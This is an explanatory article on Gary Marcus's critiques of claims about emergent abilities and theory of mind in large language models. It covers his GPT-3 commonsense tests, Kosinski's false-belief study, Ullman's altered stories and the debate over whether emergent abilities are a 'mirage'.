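# Gary Marcus on claims of emergent abilities and theory of mind in large language models

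## Before 2023: Marcus's tests of GPT-3 and the idea of emergent abilities

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus at New York University and the founder of two AI companies. He is one of the best-known critics of deep learning, the method of training large artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. Marcus accepts that the method is useful but doubts that it can produce reliable reasoning by itself. He recommends hybrids that combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, which uses explicit rules and stored facts as classical computer programs do. He told Communications of the ACM that the human mind combines both, although he expected such a hybrid to get researchers only part of the way.

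### Language models, scaling and emergent abilities

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A user supplies the beginning of a text, called a prompt, and the model extends it token by token. Many models are further trained to follow instructions. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-2, released in 2019, has less than a hundredth as many.

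As researchers make language models larger and train them on more data with more computation, the models' error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve. These regularities are called scaling laws. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) discusses abilities that are exceptions to this pattern. The paper defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results.

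Arithmetic is their plainest example. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, small versions of GPT-3 score close to zero, even as training computation grows by several orders of magnitude. The score jumps at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for Google's LaMDA. The ability to add and subtract four- or five-digit numbers appears only in the full-sized GPT-3.

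Wei and colleagues cautioned that scoring might partly explain the sudden jumps in performance. An exact-match metric counts an answer as right only if every part is right, so a model that gets more and more of the digits right can still score zero. They found that a finer measure of error did improve in the small models. They did not think scoring was the full explanation, because similar jumps occur on multiple-choice tests. In 2023 other researchers developed the point into an argument that emergence is a "mirage", which Wei rejected in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. The question is still open, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the 2022 definition and then immediately discusses the dispute.

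Another of their cases, a test called Word in Context, matters for judging Marcus. The model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when its prompt held a single worked example, and its creators suspected that the network's design or the way they had trained it was the cause. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design with 540 billion parameters, which did better than chance. On this evidence, GPT-3 failed because it was too small, not because of its design.

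### Theory of mind and false-belief tasks

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and to predict behaviour from them. Psychologists test for it in children with false-belief tasks, in which the child must predict what someone who believes something untrue will think or do. The belief has to be false because, if it were true, a child could answer correctly just by reporting the facts.

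The best-known version is the unexpected-transfer task, usually told about two girls named Sally and Anne. Sally puts her ball in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the ball to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for the ball. The right answer is the basket, since Sally did not see Anne move it, but a child who keeps track only of where the ball is will answer "the box".

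In the unexpected-contents task, a misleading label creates the false belief. An experimenter shows a child a tube labelled as sweets, opens it to reveal pencils, and closes it again. The experimenter then asks what a friend who has not looked inside will think the tube holds. The correct answer is sweets, because the friend has only the label to go on. Children who do not yet understand false belief tend to answer "pencils". Both tasks are easy to turn into short written stories, which is how researchers came to give them to language models.

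In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 computer-generated stories of the Sally and Anne type, with 1,342 questions about what the characters believed and 519 about facts. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-3 answered 90 to 100% of the factual questions correctly when the prompt included worked examples, but it reached 60% at best on the questions about beliefs. Smaller versions of the model scored 55% or less on the belief questions, so increasing the model's size improved accuracy very little.

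The set included true-belief controls, stories in which the character sees the object move and therefore knows where it is. With about four worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 did best on these controls, apparently because it named the object's latest location in every story, which is correct for true-belief stories but not false-belief ones. Sap and colleagues concluded that scaling alone was probably not the best route to social intelligence. They published in October 2022, four months before Michal Kosinski claimed that theory of mind had emerged in newer GPT models.

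### The August 2020 tests

Marcus had by then been testing GPT models for nearly three years. In January 2020 he published a list of easy questions that GPT-2 got wrong. When GPT-3 came out, he began a longer list with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who works on commonsense reasoning. OpenAI did not give them access, so Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who had it, ran the prompts for them.

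In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis (2020) published all 157 results from about 80 distinct prompts. Summers-Stay ran most of the prompts twice, once at "temperature" zero, where GPT-3 always returns the continuation to which it assigns the highest probability, and once with some randomness. The prompts, mostly unfinished stories, tested biological, physical, spatial, temporal, psychological and social reasoning, as well as judging what a person can see, keeping track of people and objects, and doing simple sums. Marcus and Davis graded the continuations by hand and counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

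In one story, a thirsty person with a blocked nose pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer's suit trousers are stained, but he has a clean and stylish bathing suit. In GPT-3's continuation, he wears the bathing suit to court. In the story closest to theory of mind, a child named Alexander sees a cat and points it out to another child, Chloe, who goes to pet it. GPT-3 completed the story with Chloe unaware that Alexander had seen the cat.

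In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review, Marcus and Davis argued that GPT-3 learns how people use words in relation to other words but nothing about the world those words describe. In their account, GPT-3 said the drinker had died because similar phrases often follow passages of that kind. They concluded that a hundred times more data had made its text more fluent than GPT-2's but left the same weaknesses.

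The way Marcus and Davis chose their prompts limits what the tests can support. They designed the prompts to be hard. More seriously, they first tried them on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They discarded the prompts that the game handled well and kept no record of them. They therefore called their totals "essentially meaningless" and warned other researchers against using the collection as a benchmark. The tests show real failures, but they can't be used to estimate how common such failures were.

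The other objection is that a failure may be the fault of the prompt. Gwern (2020), a pseudonymous writer who had early access to GPT-3, argued that sampling from a model can prove the presence of knowledge but never its absence, since a different prompt might have brought the knowledge out. In Marcus and Davis's own tests, GPT-3 garbled a question about a jury until they removed a stray space from the end of the prompt, after which it gave the right number. Gwern also reports that better prompts took GPT-3 above 70% on the Word in Context test, which complicates the claim that the model was too small to pass it.

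Marcus and Davis anticipated this objection. They showed that GPT-3 does call the juice mixture safe if the prompt first announces a quiz about dangerous mixtures and offers two options. They complained that a user cannot know in advance which wording will work. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher, later said it was unfair to test the model without telling it that the tester wanted correct answers. Davis (2022) responded with further trials in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*. In one, Davis gave GPT-3 several worked sums in unary notation, where 111 stands for three, and it then got four new sums wrong.

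The two sides were partly discussing different things, since Gwern's rule is about what a model can do at its best and Marcus and Davis cared about how it responds to an ordinary user's prompt. Marcus and Davis's results are good evidence that GPT-3 was unreliable, but much weaker evidence for the larger claim that it had learned nothing about the world. If a model had no information about grape juice, rewording the question should not improve its answers.

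### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

In early 2022 Marcus made a general case against relying on scaling in his essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Enthusiasts for scaling reasoned that since bigger models had predictably done better, still bigger ones would eventually reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can reason as broadly as a person. Marcus replied that the scaling laws published by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well a model predicts words, not how well it comprehends them. He added that these laws are observed trends, not laws of nature like gravity, and compared them to Moore's law, the trend in chip production that held for decades and then arguably began to slow.

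Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun publicly ridiculed the essay, as Marcus recalled in Fortune (2025). He has since said that he wrote it too soon, but maintains that much of it was borne out. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he granted that scaling had "undeniably helped" but denied that it had solved any of the problems on his list.

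Marcus was right on the narrow point that a curve fitted to past models does not guarantee how future ones will perform. The work on emergent abilities also supports him, because it found that the smooth curve for word prediction does not predict which abilities a larger model will have. But the same uncertainty means that a larger model might gain abilities that earlier ones lacked. Wei and colleagues counted dozens of tasks on which the largest models of 2022 still did no better than chance, and they considered those tasks the most likely to show the next sudden improvement.

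### The exchange with Scott Alexander

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, revisited Marcus's lists in *My Bet* (Alexander, 2022). He described a cycle in which a company releases a model, Marcus finds trivial tasks that it fails and says they require real intelligence, a bigger model of the same kind does those tasks, and Marcus finds new ones. Alexander gave the latest version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and judged that it got between five and seven right. On six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, he judged that the new version got four and a half right. He did not claim to have refuted Marcus. He wrote that humans may have some kind of intelligence that GPT models lack, but that none of Marcus's examples had identified it, since the next model corrected each failure within a year or two.

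In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that the models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly. He thought their errors still had the same cause, the lack of an internal model of the physical and social world. Correcting one example leaves the class of error in place, and a tester can soon find another. He also raised the possibility of contamination, meaning that a model's training text may already contain the test questions or similar ones. Marcus and Davis had published their prompts online, and OpenAI kept its training data secret. Alexander had tried to rule this out by running a similar question of his own alongside each of Marcus's, a sensible but small check.

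Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, then reran 80 prompts on the newer model. They counted 40 successes, or 50%, against 45% in 2020, and called the improvement slight. They also pointed out that Alexander couldn't have detected any decline, because he tested only prompts that the old model had failed. They found some decline. When asked how many frogs are on a log if there were six, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

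The comparison with 45% understates the newer model's improvement, however, because the 2020 figure combines runs at temperature zero with runs at the more random setting, while the 2022 tests used only a random setting. In 2020, 23 of the 75 random runs succeeded, or 31%. Compared with that, 50% is a sizeable gain, though part of it may come from how Marcus and Davis chose the prompts. Questions picked because one version of a model failed them will tend to look easier for the next. The rerun provides even less evidence about theory of mind. GPT-3 now passed the story of Chloe and the cat, but only by having Chloe step in a puddle, which leaves open what she knew about Alexander. Davis mentions about ten more trials with that story in which GPT-3 answered correctly, but he left them out of his published list.

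Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access to it. Alexander declined, and the discussion moved to whether AI needs a new paradigm. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus put the probability that it does at 90%, against Alexander's 60%, and the probability that AI needs some symbol manipulation at 80%, against Alexander's 34%. He denied having claimed proof and said that the failures were evidence for trying alternatives. He also said he would change his mind if a model just like GPT-3, only bigger, could take in whole novels and films and answer subtle questions about the characters' conflicts and motives.

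Rerunning an old list of problems could not show which view was right, since both men expected the next model to do better on it. The test has to use new problems of the same class, written before anyone has seen how the model answers them, with the form of the prompt fixed in advance. If the error rate on these problems falls towards the human rate as models grow, that would support Alexander's account. If models master the published problems but still fail new variants about as often as before, that would support Marcus's. The model's design also matters because, as Marcus pointed out, both camps could claim victory if a later system were half language model and half symbolic program.

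The perturbation test is an easy way to make new variants of a known problem. It changes a small detail so that the right answer changes, and it works well with false-belief stories. If Sally watches through the window while Anne moves the ball from the basket to the box, the right answer is "the box", but a model that has only learned the usual answer from many tellings of the story will probably still answer "the basket".

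## February 2023: Kosinski's claim and the replies by Marcus, Davis and Ullman

Michal Kosinski, a computational psychologist at Stanford's Graduate School of Business, had put together 20 variations on the unexpected-contents task and given them to early GPT models. The models did badly, so he set the project aside. In January 2023 he tried again with OpenAI's newest models. *Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans* (Gilson 2023) quotes him recalling that "suddenly, the model started getting all of those tasks right". In February, he released the results as a preprint, before peer review. *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski 2023) reported that the latest GPT-3 model solved more than 90% of false-belief tasks.

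### The stories and the scoring

The test consisted of 40 short stories, half about unexpected contents and half about unexpected transfers. The classic versions might have been in the models' training data, so research assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote new ones. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, cannot see inside it, and reads the label. In another, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box.

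The model had to continue three unfinished sentences about each story. In one sentence about the bag, Sam opens it and sees what it is full of, which tests whether the model has kept track of the facts. GPT-3.5 gave "popcorn" a probability of 100%. For a sentence about what Sam believes the bag is full of, it gave "chocolate" 99%. Kosinski worried that any mention of a belief might hint that the belief was false, so he added an indirect sentence, in which Sam is delighted to have found the bag because of what she loves eating. For that sentence, "chocolate" got 82% and "popcorn" 14%. He ran everything at temperature zero and reset the model after each sentence so that one answer could not influence the next.

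Each story also had a reversed version with the two objects or places swapped. A task counted as solved only if the model got all six answers right, which someone guessing between two words would do once in 64 attempts. Even a model that answered each question correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only 53% of the tasks.

Kosinski tested GPT-1, GPT-2, six models in the GPT-3 family and Bloom, an open model about as large as the biggest GPT-3. In March 2023 he added GPT-4. "Davinci" is OpenAI's name for the largest GPT-3 models, and davinci-003 is the one that Kosinski calls GPT-3.5. The second and third versions of the preprint give different figures:

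| Model | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-001 (2020) | about 30%, below five-year-olds | about 40%, level with children of three and a half |
| davinci-002 (January 2022) | 70%, level with seven-year-olds | 70%, level with six-year-olds |
| davinci-003 (November 2022) | 93%, level with nine-year-olds | 90%, level with seven-year-olds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | not tested | 95%, better than seven-year-olds |

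Davinci-002 scored 43% in both versions 2 and 3 of Kosinski's paper, but the mental age matched to that score changed. In version 2, Kosinski matched it to an average five-year-old. In version 3, he took the children's results from a different publication and matched it to a child of three and a half. The ages are therefore only a rough measure. Children also usually take the test with toys or drawings and answer yes-or-no questions, which Kosinski argued makes it easier for them than his version was for the models.

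Kosinski ran two further checks on the example stories. In one, he scrambled the words of each story 10,000 times and gave the results to GPT-3.5. It got all three answers right for 3% of the scrambled bag stories and 11% of the scrambled cat stories, where guessing would give 12.5%. So the model was not just responding to how often each word appeared. The check can't rule out that it had learned the usual plot of a false-belief story, because scrambling the words destroys the plot too.

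The other check is better evidence. Kosinski gave the model the cat story one sentence at a time, with two extra sentences in which the cat changes places while John is there. Once John had put the cat in the basket, the model gave an 80% probability that he would look for it there. This fell to 10% when Mark moved the cat while John was present, rose again when John put it back, and stayed high when Mark moved it while John was away. If the model had always predicted that John would look where he last put the cat, the probability would not have fallen when Mark first moved it.

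But this was only one story, and it did not count towards the scores. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, point out that Kosinski wrote only false-belief stories. Reversing a story swaps the words but leaves the belief false, so a model could answer every belief question about containers correctly by naming whatever is on the label. True-belief controls would have revealed this strategy, and Kosinski added them in a revised study published in 2024.

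### From the scores to "spontaneously emerged"

Kosinski based his conclusion on the fact that larger and newer models scored higher. He saw no sign that anyone had deliberately built theory of mind into the models, and no research showing that scientists knew how to. He therefore proposed that it had arisen as a by-product of learning language. Text is full of characters who believe different things, and a model that can track each character's beliefs will predict the text better. He added that theory of mind develops late in people who have had little exposure to language.

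The scores only partly fit the 2022 definition of an emergent ability. Models of up to 6.7 billion parameters solved almost none of the tasks, while davinci-001, with 175 billion, solved 30 to 40%, the kind of jump Wei and colleagues described. But davinci-002 and davinci-003 also have 175 billion parameters by the estimates Kosinski used, so the rise from about 40% to 90% came with no increase in size. OpenAI had most likely changed how it trained the models, which could have taught them theory of mind or just made them better at this kind of test.

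Kosinski considered that the models might have solved the tasks by exploiting some unknown pattern in language. He thought this would be extraordinary, since the psychologists who designed the tasks had presumably not noticed it. It would also cast doubt on decades of research, because if a machine can pass without theory of mind, perhaps people can too. His argument leaves the reader to choose between crediting the models with theory of mind and doubting the tests. Both options assume that the models had really passed, which Marcus, Davis and Ullman disputed in their replies.

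### "How Not to Test GPT-3"

Marcus and Davis replied later that month in *How Not to Test GPT-3*, a post on Marcus's Substack. Psychologists have been publishing on false-belief tasks since 1983, and training data drawn from a large part of the internet probably includes many of their discussions. Gilson quotes Marcus and Davis's suggestion that GPT "may have memorized the answer[s]". The post also described altered stories that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, got wrong, including one about a bookmark and another in Spanish.

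In the bookmark story, Anne leaves her bookmark at page 120 of *The Fellowship of the Ring*. While she is out of the room, her brother reads the book and leaves the bookmark at page 60. One reader of the post asked ChatGPT to explain its answer, and it replied that Anne would come back, see the bookmark at page 60 and assume she had left it there. The reader then asked where Anne thinks the bookmark is, with nothing in the story to suggest she had looked at the book again, and ChatGPT said page 120. ChatGPT also answered correctly when the same reader made up stories about switched cups of poison and about car keys that someone moves after a night of drinking. Another reader got the right answer to the bookmark story by adding that the brother had not told Anne what he did.

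So the bookmark story was a poor test, because it left open what Anne had seen. The readers' successes are also weak evidence. Each rests on one or a few runs of a chatbot whose answers vary, and people are more likely to post the runs that support their view. One reader entered the Spanish story word for word, got a different answer from the one in the post, and judged it correct. Another complained that the post gave no temperature setting. Kosinski's 40 stories, scored by a fixed rule, are better evidence of how often the model succeeds than anything in the post or its comments.

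The charge of memorisation does not depend on the bookmark, though, and its strength depends on what the model is supposed to have memorised. If the charge is that the model had stored the questions with their answers, Kosinski answers it well by saying that his stories were new to the models. A model could not have learned the answer "popcorn" from an article about the original task. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview, makes the same distinction. It describes older published test sets as likely to have been in GPT-4's training data, but Kosinski's stories as handcrafted to prevent memorisation.

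New wording gives much less protection if the model had learned the plot. Shapira and colleagues set two of Kosinski's stories side by side, one about a bottle of beer labelled "wine" and the other about a hard drive of audio files labelled "video files". The two match almost phrase by phrase. A model trained on many accounts of the original task could fit new objects into the usual plot and give the usual answer.

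The model could have memorised the stories, but that doesn't show that it did. Most of the literature on false belief is older than any of these models, so davinci-001 was presumably trained on much of it too, yet it solved fewer than half of the tasks. Exposure alone can't explain the scores, although a later model may have learned more from the same material. Reading about false beliefs is also a way to learn to reason about them, and we don't conclude that a child who has heard many such stories lacks theory of mind. A perturbation test can help distinguish a memorised plot from a general ability.

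### Ullman's altered stories

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, tested GPT-3.5 on eight altered versions of Kosinski's bag and cat stories. He used Kosinski's method, and GPT-3.5 was the best model in Kosinski's first results. He posted the first version of his paper, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, on 16 February 2023. Each alteration changes what a character can see or has reason to believe. In the bag stories, Sam should now think the bag holds popcorn, or at least have no reason to think it holds chocolate. In the cat stories, the right answer is now the box. The table gives the model's most likely word and its probability, first for the sentence that mentions a belief and then for the indirect one, about what Sam loves eating or where the character will look.

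| Alteration | Belief sentence | Indirect sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | chocolate, 95% | popcorn, 58% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate, 98% | chocolate, 78% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag holds popcorn, and she believes the friend | chocolate, 97% | chocolate, 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate, 87% | chocolate, 63% |
| The cat's containers are a glass chest and a clear plastic box | chest, 94% | chest, 90% |
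| The cat sits on the basket and then on the box, and John looks around the room | basket, 97% | basket, 74% |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat, and John believes him | basket, 97% | basket, 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | basket, 99% | basket, 54% |

GPT-3.5 gave the standard false-belief answer 15 times out of 16. It failed the story with the glass chest even when John looked carefully around the room. It also failed a story in which the containers were opaque but the cat's tail stuck out of the box.

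The story about Mark is the most revealing because it adds no new object or event, and Mark's belief is no harder to work out than John's. Ullman suggested that the model might have fixed on the pattern of someone looking for a thing where it isn't, perhaps because it had seen many Sally-Anne stories in training. An experiment can test this version of the suspicion about memorised plots, and the result supports it.

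Some of the other stories are less clear tests. If Sam can neither read the label nor see into the bag, she has no grounds for either answer, yet the unfinished sentence requires one. The story with the phone call still ends by saying that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which might confuse a human reader too. Ullman noted that the failure with "on" might come from poor reasoning about space rather than a lack of theory of mind.

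The alterations shifted the model's probabilities, but not enough to change its answers. In Kosinski's original stories, the indirect sentences gave "popcorn" 14% and "box" 0%. "Popcorn" rose to 35% when Sam had written the label herself, and "box" rose to 25% when the cat sat on top of the box and to 43% when the question was about Mark. Together with Kosinski's sentence-by-sentence check, these shifts suggest that GPT-3.5 had learned something about how a character's absence affects what the character believes. It rarely extended this to other ways of finding things out, such as looking through glass or hearing from a friend.

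Ullman's earlier version listed the table's one right answer as a failure, reporting that the model also chose "chocolate" in the indirect sentence about the transparent bag. He later traced this to an extra space before one of the sentences and corrected it. Marcus and Davis had run into the same problem in 2020, when a stray space spoiled GPT-3's answer about a jury. A model is fragile if an extra space can change its answer about Sam's beliefs, but the episode also gives critics, as well as proponents, a reason not to draw strong conclusions from a single wording of a single story.

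### Scepticism and telling failures

Ullman argued that anyone testing a machine for theory of mind should start with a strong presumption that it lacks the ability, because people readily see minds where there are none, such as in the wind.

He also argued that a telling failure should outweigh a high average. If a machine gets 100 easy products such as 5 × 5 right but completely fails on 213 × 261, it would be wrong to credit it with over 99% success at multiplication, because the failure suggests that it memorised its tables and never learned the method.

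The example is flawed because many people who know how to multiply would also get 213 × 261 wrong without pen and paper. People fail false-belief items as well. In *Do Large Language Models Know What Humans Know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave a written false-belief task to human participants and to GPT-3. According to a summary on the Cognitive Science Society's website, people got 83% of the items right and GPT-3 got 75%. If a single failure showed that someone lacks theory of mind, many of the participants would lack it. Those were ordinary items, and people might do better or worse on Ullman's, which he gave only to the model. He also did not list every alteration he tried, so his results do not show how often GPT-3.5 failed.

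The rule can be defended if it takes into account the kind of failure. A person who loses track of a story will make varied mistakes. Nearly all of GPT-3.5's mistakes fit the standard plot, even in the story about Mark, which should be easy for anyone who can follow the original. When a reader of *How Not to Test GPT-3* joked that humans have no such edge cases, Marcus replied that humans have different problems. Shapira and colleagues considered Ullman's counterexamples sufficient to show that the models had not robustly acquired theory of mind. The evidence supports that conclusion, which is narrower than saying that the models had no theory of mind at all.

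Ullman expected later models might pass his stories too, but he denied that this would force anyone to accept Kosinski's choice. People judge whether something has a mind by how it produces its behaviour as well as by the behaviour itself. We can ignore a recorded voice that wishes us a nice day, though it would be rude to ignore a person who said the same. He argued that a false-belief task can likewise be a sound test for children, who learn from far less text and probably have differently structured minds, and still prove little about a language model. The weakness of this position is that no set of right answers could refute it. Refuting it would require looking inside the model, and Ullman conceded that it is hard to know what is in there.

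Ullman did not think theory of mind was beyond machines. He recommended combining language models with existing programs that represent beliefs and goals explicitly, which is close to the hybrid systems that Marcus favours. He declined to publish a method for generating more altered stories because, he argued, a future model could train on them and pass without anyone learning what it had understood. In a footnote he apologised to future researchers because his own paper would probably have the same effect.

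## Spring 2023: secret training data and the "mirage" paper

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a few weeks after Marcus and Davis had replied to Kosinski. In a post that Communications of the ACM republished, Marcus called the model both amazing and a failure. It did "astonishingly well" on standardised tests such as the SAT and the LSAT (the American law school entrance exam), and organisations such as Khan Academy had already built it into their products. But it still made things up, and Marcus thought the limitations section of OpenAI's report read like a reprise of "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". As far as he could tell, GPT-4 was quantitatively but not qualitatively better than GPT-3.5.

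He also complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the model's size, design or training data, so outsiders could not explain its successes or predict its failures. He wrote that they had "no way of anticipating which problems it will work on".

Later that month, Microsoft researchers published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper that described GPT-4 as an early and still incomplete version of AGI. Marcus replied that the label was too loose to mean much, since one could say the same of a calculator. His more serious objection was that nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI could check whether GPT-4 really reasoned without knowing what was in its training data. Reports of contamination had already appeared. Davis had also told him that OpenAI was now adding users' experiments to the training data, so anyone who tested the model on a new problem might be helping to train the next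 version on it. Marcus concluded that scientists could no longer test the most important question, whether the models generalise to new cases. He demanded transparency and said that without it, people should consider shutting the projects down.

That conclusion goes a little too far. A researcher can still write an unpublished problem and try it once, as Ullman did with his altered stories. But the researcher can't find out how closely the problem resembles something in the training text, or safely reuse it on the next model. Secrecy also makes it harder to support a claim that an ability has emerged, because the 2022 definition requires comparing smaller models with larger ones. Kosinski could add GPT-4 to his results, but he could not say how large it was or what OpenAI had trained it on. As with davinci-003, its higher score may not have come from scale.

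### How steady improvement can look like a leap

In April 2023, three computer scientists at Stanford argued that many of the sudden jumps came from the way researchers had scored the answers (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023). Their paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

Their argument starts from the scaling laws. Suppose that a model's average error in predicting a token, which researchers measure as cross-entropy, falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

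error = (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative.

Cross-entropy on a single token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right token. Call that probability p. Then

p = exp(−(N/c)^α),

which rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows.

Now suppose that the right answer is L tokens long and the researcher uses an exact-match metric. If the model's errors on different tokens are independent, it gets the whole answer right with a probability of about p^L. A researcher who prefers to give partial credit can count the tokens that would have to change to make the answer right, a measure called token edit distance. On average this is about L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For an answer of five tokens, the two scores look like this:

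| Probability of getting each token right | Exact-match score | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 removes one and a half wrong tokens per answer and adds 30 points to the exact-match score. The next increase, from 0.80 to 0.95, removes only half as many wrong tokens but adds 44 points. A researcher who looked only at the exact-match column might think something new had happened inside the larger models.

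Small test sets make the illusion stronger. A model with p = 0.25 would get about one five-token answer in a thousand right, so it would most likely score zero on a 100-question test and look unable to do a task on which it was slowly improving.

Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors on different tokens are not independent. They use the formula only to show that a smooth improvement can produce curves shaped like the published ones.

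Multiple-choice tests need a separate explanation, because the model only has to pick one option. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had cited jumps on such tests as a reason to think that scoring did not fully explain emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that multiple-choice grading can also turn a small change in probability into a large change in score. With two options, a model that gives the right one a probability of 0.49 scores zero, and a model that gives it 0.51 scores full marks. The Brier score, here the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right option, changes only from 0.26 to 0.24.

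### The three tests

The first test used arithmetic, the best-known example of an emergent ability. Schaeffer and colleagues asked four models of the GPT-3 family, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Each prompt included two worked examples. When the answers had four or five digits, the exact-match score stayed low and then rose sharply as the models grew. When the same answers were scored by token edit distance, performance improved steadily with size. The researchers then generated more questions to measure low scores more precisely, and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. Exact-match scores also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

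But four models are not many for drawing a smooth curve. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the second largest, and these results can't show what happens between those two sizes.

For the second test, they went through published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks put together by hundreds of researchers. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. More than 92% of the emergent abilities on a list Wei had compiled by hand appeared under two metrics, multiple-choice grading and exact match. That percentage is informative because BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and the jumps did not show up under the other metrics. The team also took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had seemed to improve suddenly under multiple-choice grading and rescored them with the Brier score, which made the jumps disappear.

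They also warned that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, there are some 88,000 combinations in which to look for a jump, and a few will probably show one by chance.

In the third test, the researchers deliberately created "emergence" in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported it before. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted only the reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger networks. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed the same effect when they got credit only for classifying every character in a group correctly. The test shows that a harsh metric is enough to produce a leap, but not that harsh metrics produced all the leaps in language models.

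Schaeffer and colleagues write that their paper should not be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. Schaeffer was bolder in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, where he said that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. He also said that if AGI emerges, "we should be able to see it coming", which is a broader forecast than the experiments support.

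### Replies to the paper

Wei answered that for many tasks, exact match is the metric people care about. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is still useless, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. He also said that softer metrics do not always remove the jump. On a task that asks the model to transcribe words into the phonetic alphabet, cross-entropy has a large kink, and on another BIG-Bench task several partial-credit metrics rise sharply at the same model size.

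Alex Tamkin, a research scientist at Anthropic, made a similar point in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. He praised how the paper breaks multistep tasks into parts, but said the literature shows discontinuities even when the answer takes a single step or the metric is continuous. If he and Wei are right, the paper explains many of the jumps but not all.

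Other critics thought the paper had dealt with sharpness but not with unpredictability, the other half of the 2022 definition. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that it does not explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, and that in this sense the abilities are still unpredictable. Wei agreed that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it let researchers forecast a larger model's exact-match score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could do this. The finer measure of error in his own 2022 paper had not let him predict when the scores would rise.

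In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak explained why the forecast is hard. He compared a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises abruptly. This part of the comparison supports the mirage paper, but a forecaster also needs to know the height of the hurdle, and for many real tasks nobody does. A long chain of reasoning succeeds only if every step does, and people often can't divide a task into steps until they have solved it. Barak concluded that even someone who could predict a model's error exactly might not know which tasks it would solve that a model trained with a tenth of the computation would not.

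### Predicting abilities from scale

Schaeffer returned to the problem with a larger group in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which followed individual multiple-choice questions through each stage of scoring, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. The first stage measures the probability that a model gives to the right answer out of everything it could write next. On a set of school science questions, this probability rose in close step with training computation for about 90% of the questions. The next stage compares the right answer with only the other options offered, which reduced the share of questions showing that close relationship to about 40%. Marking answers as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

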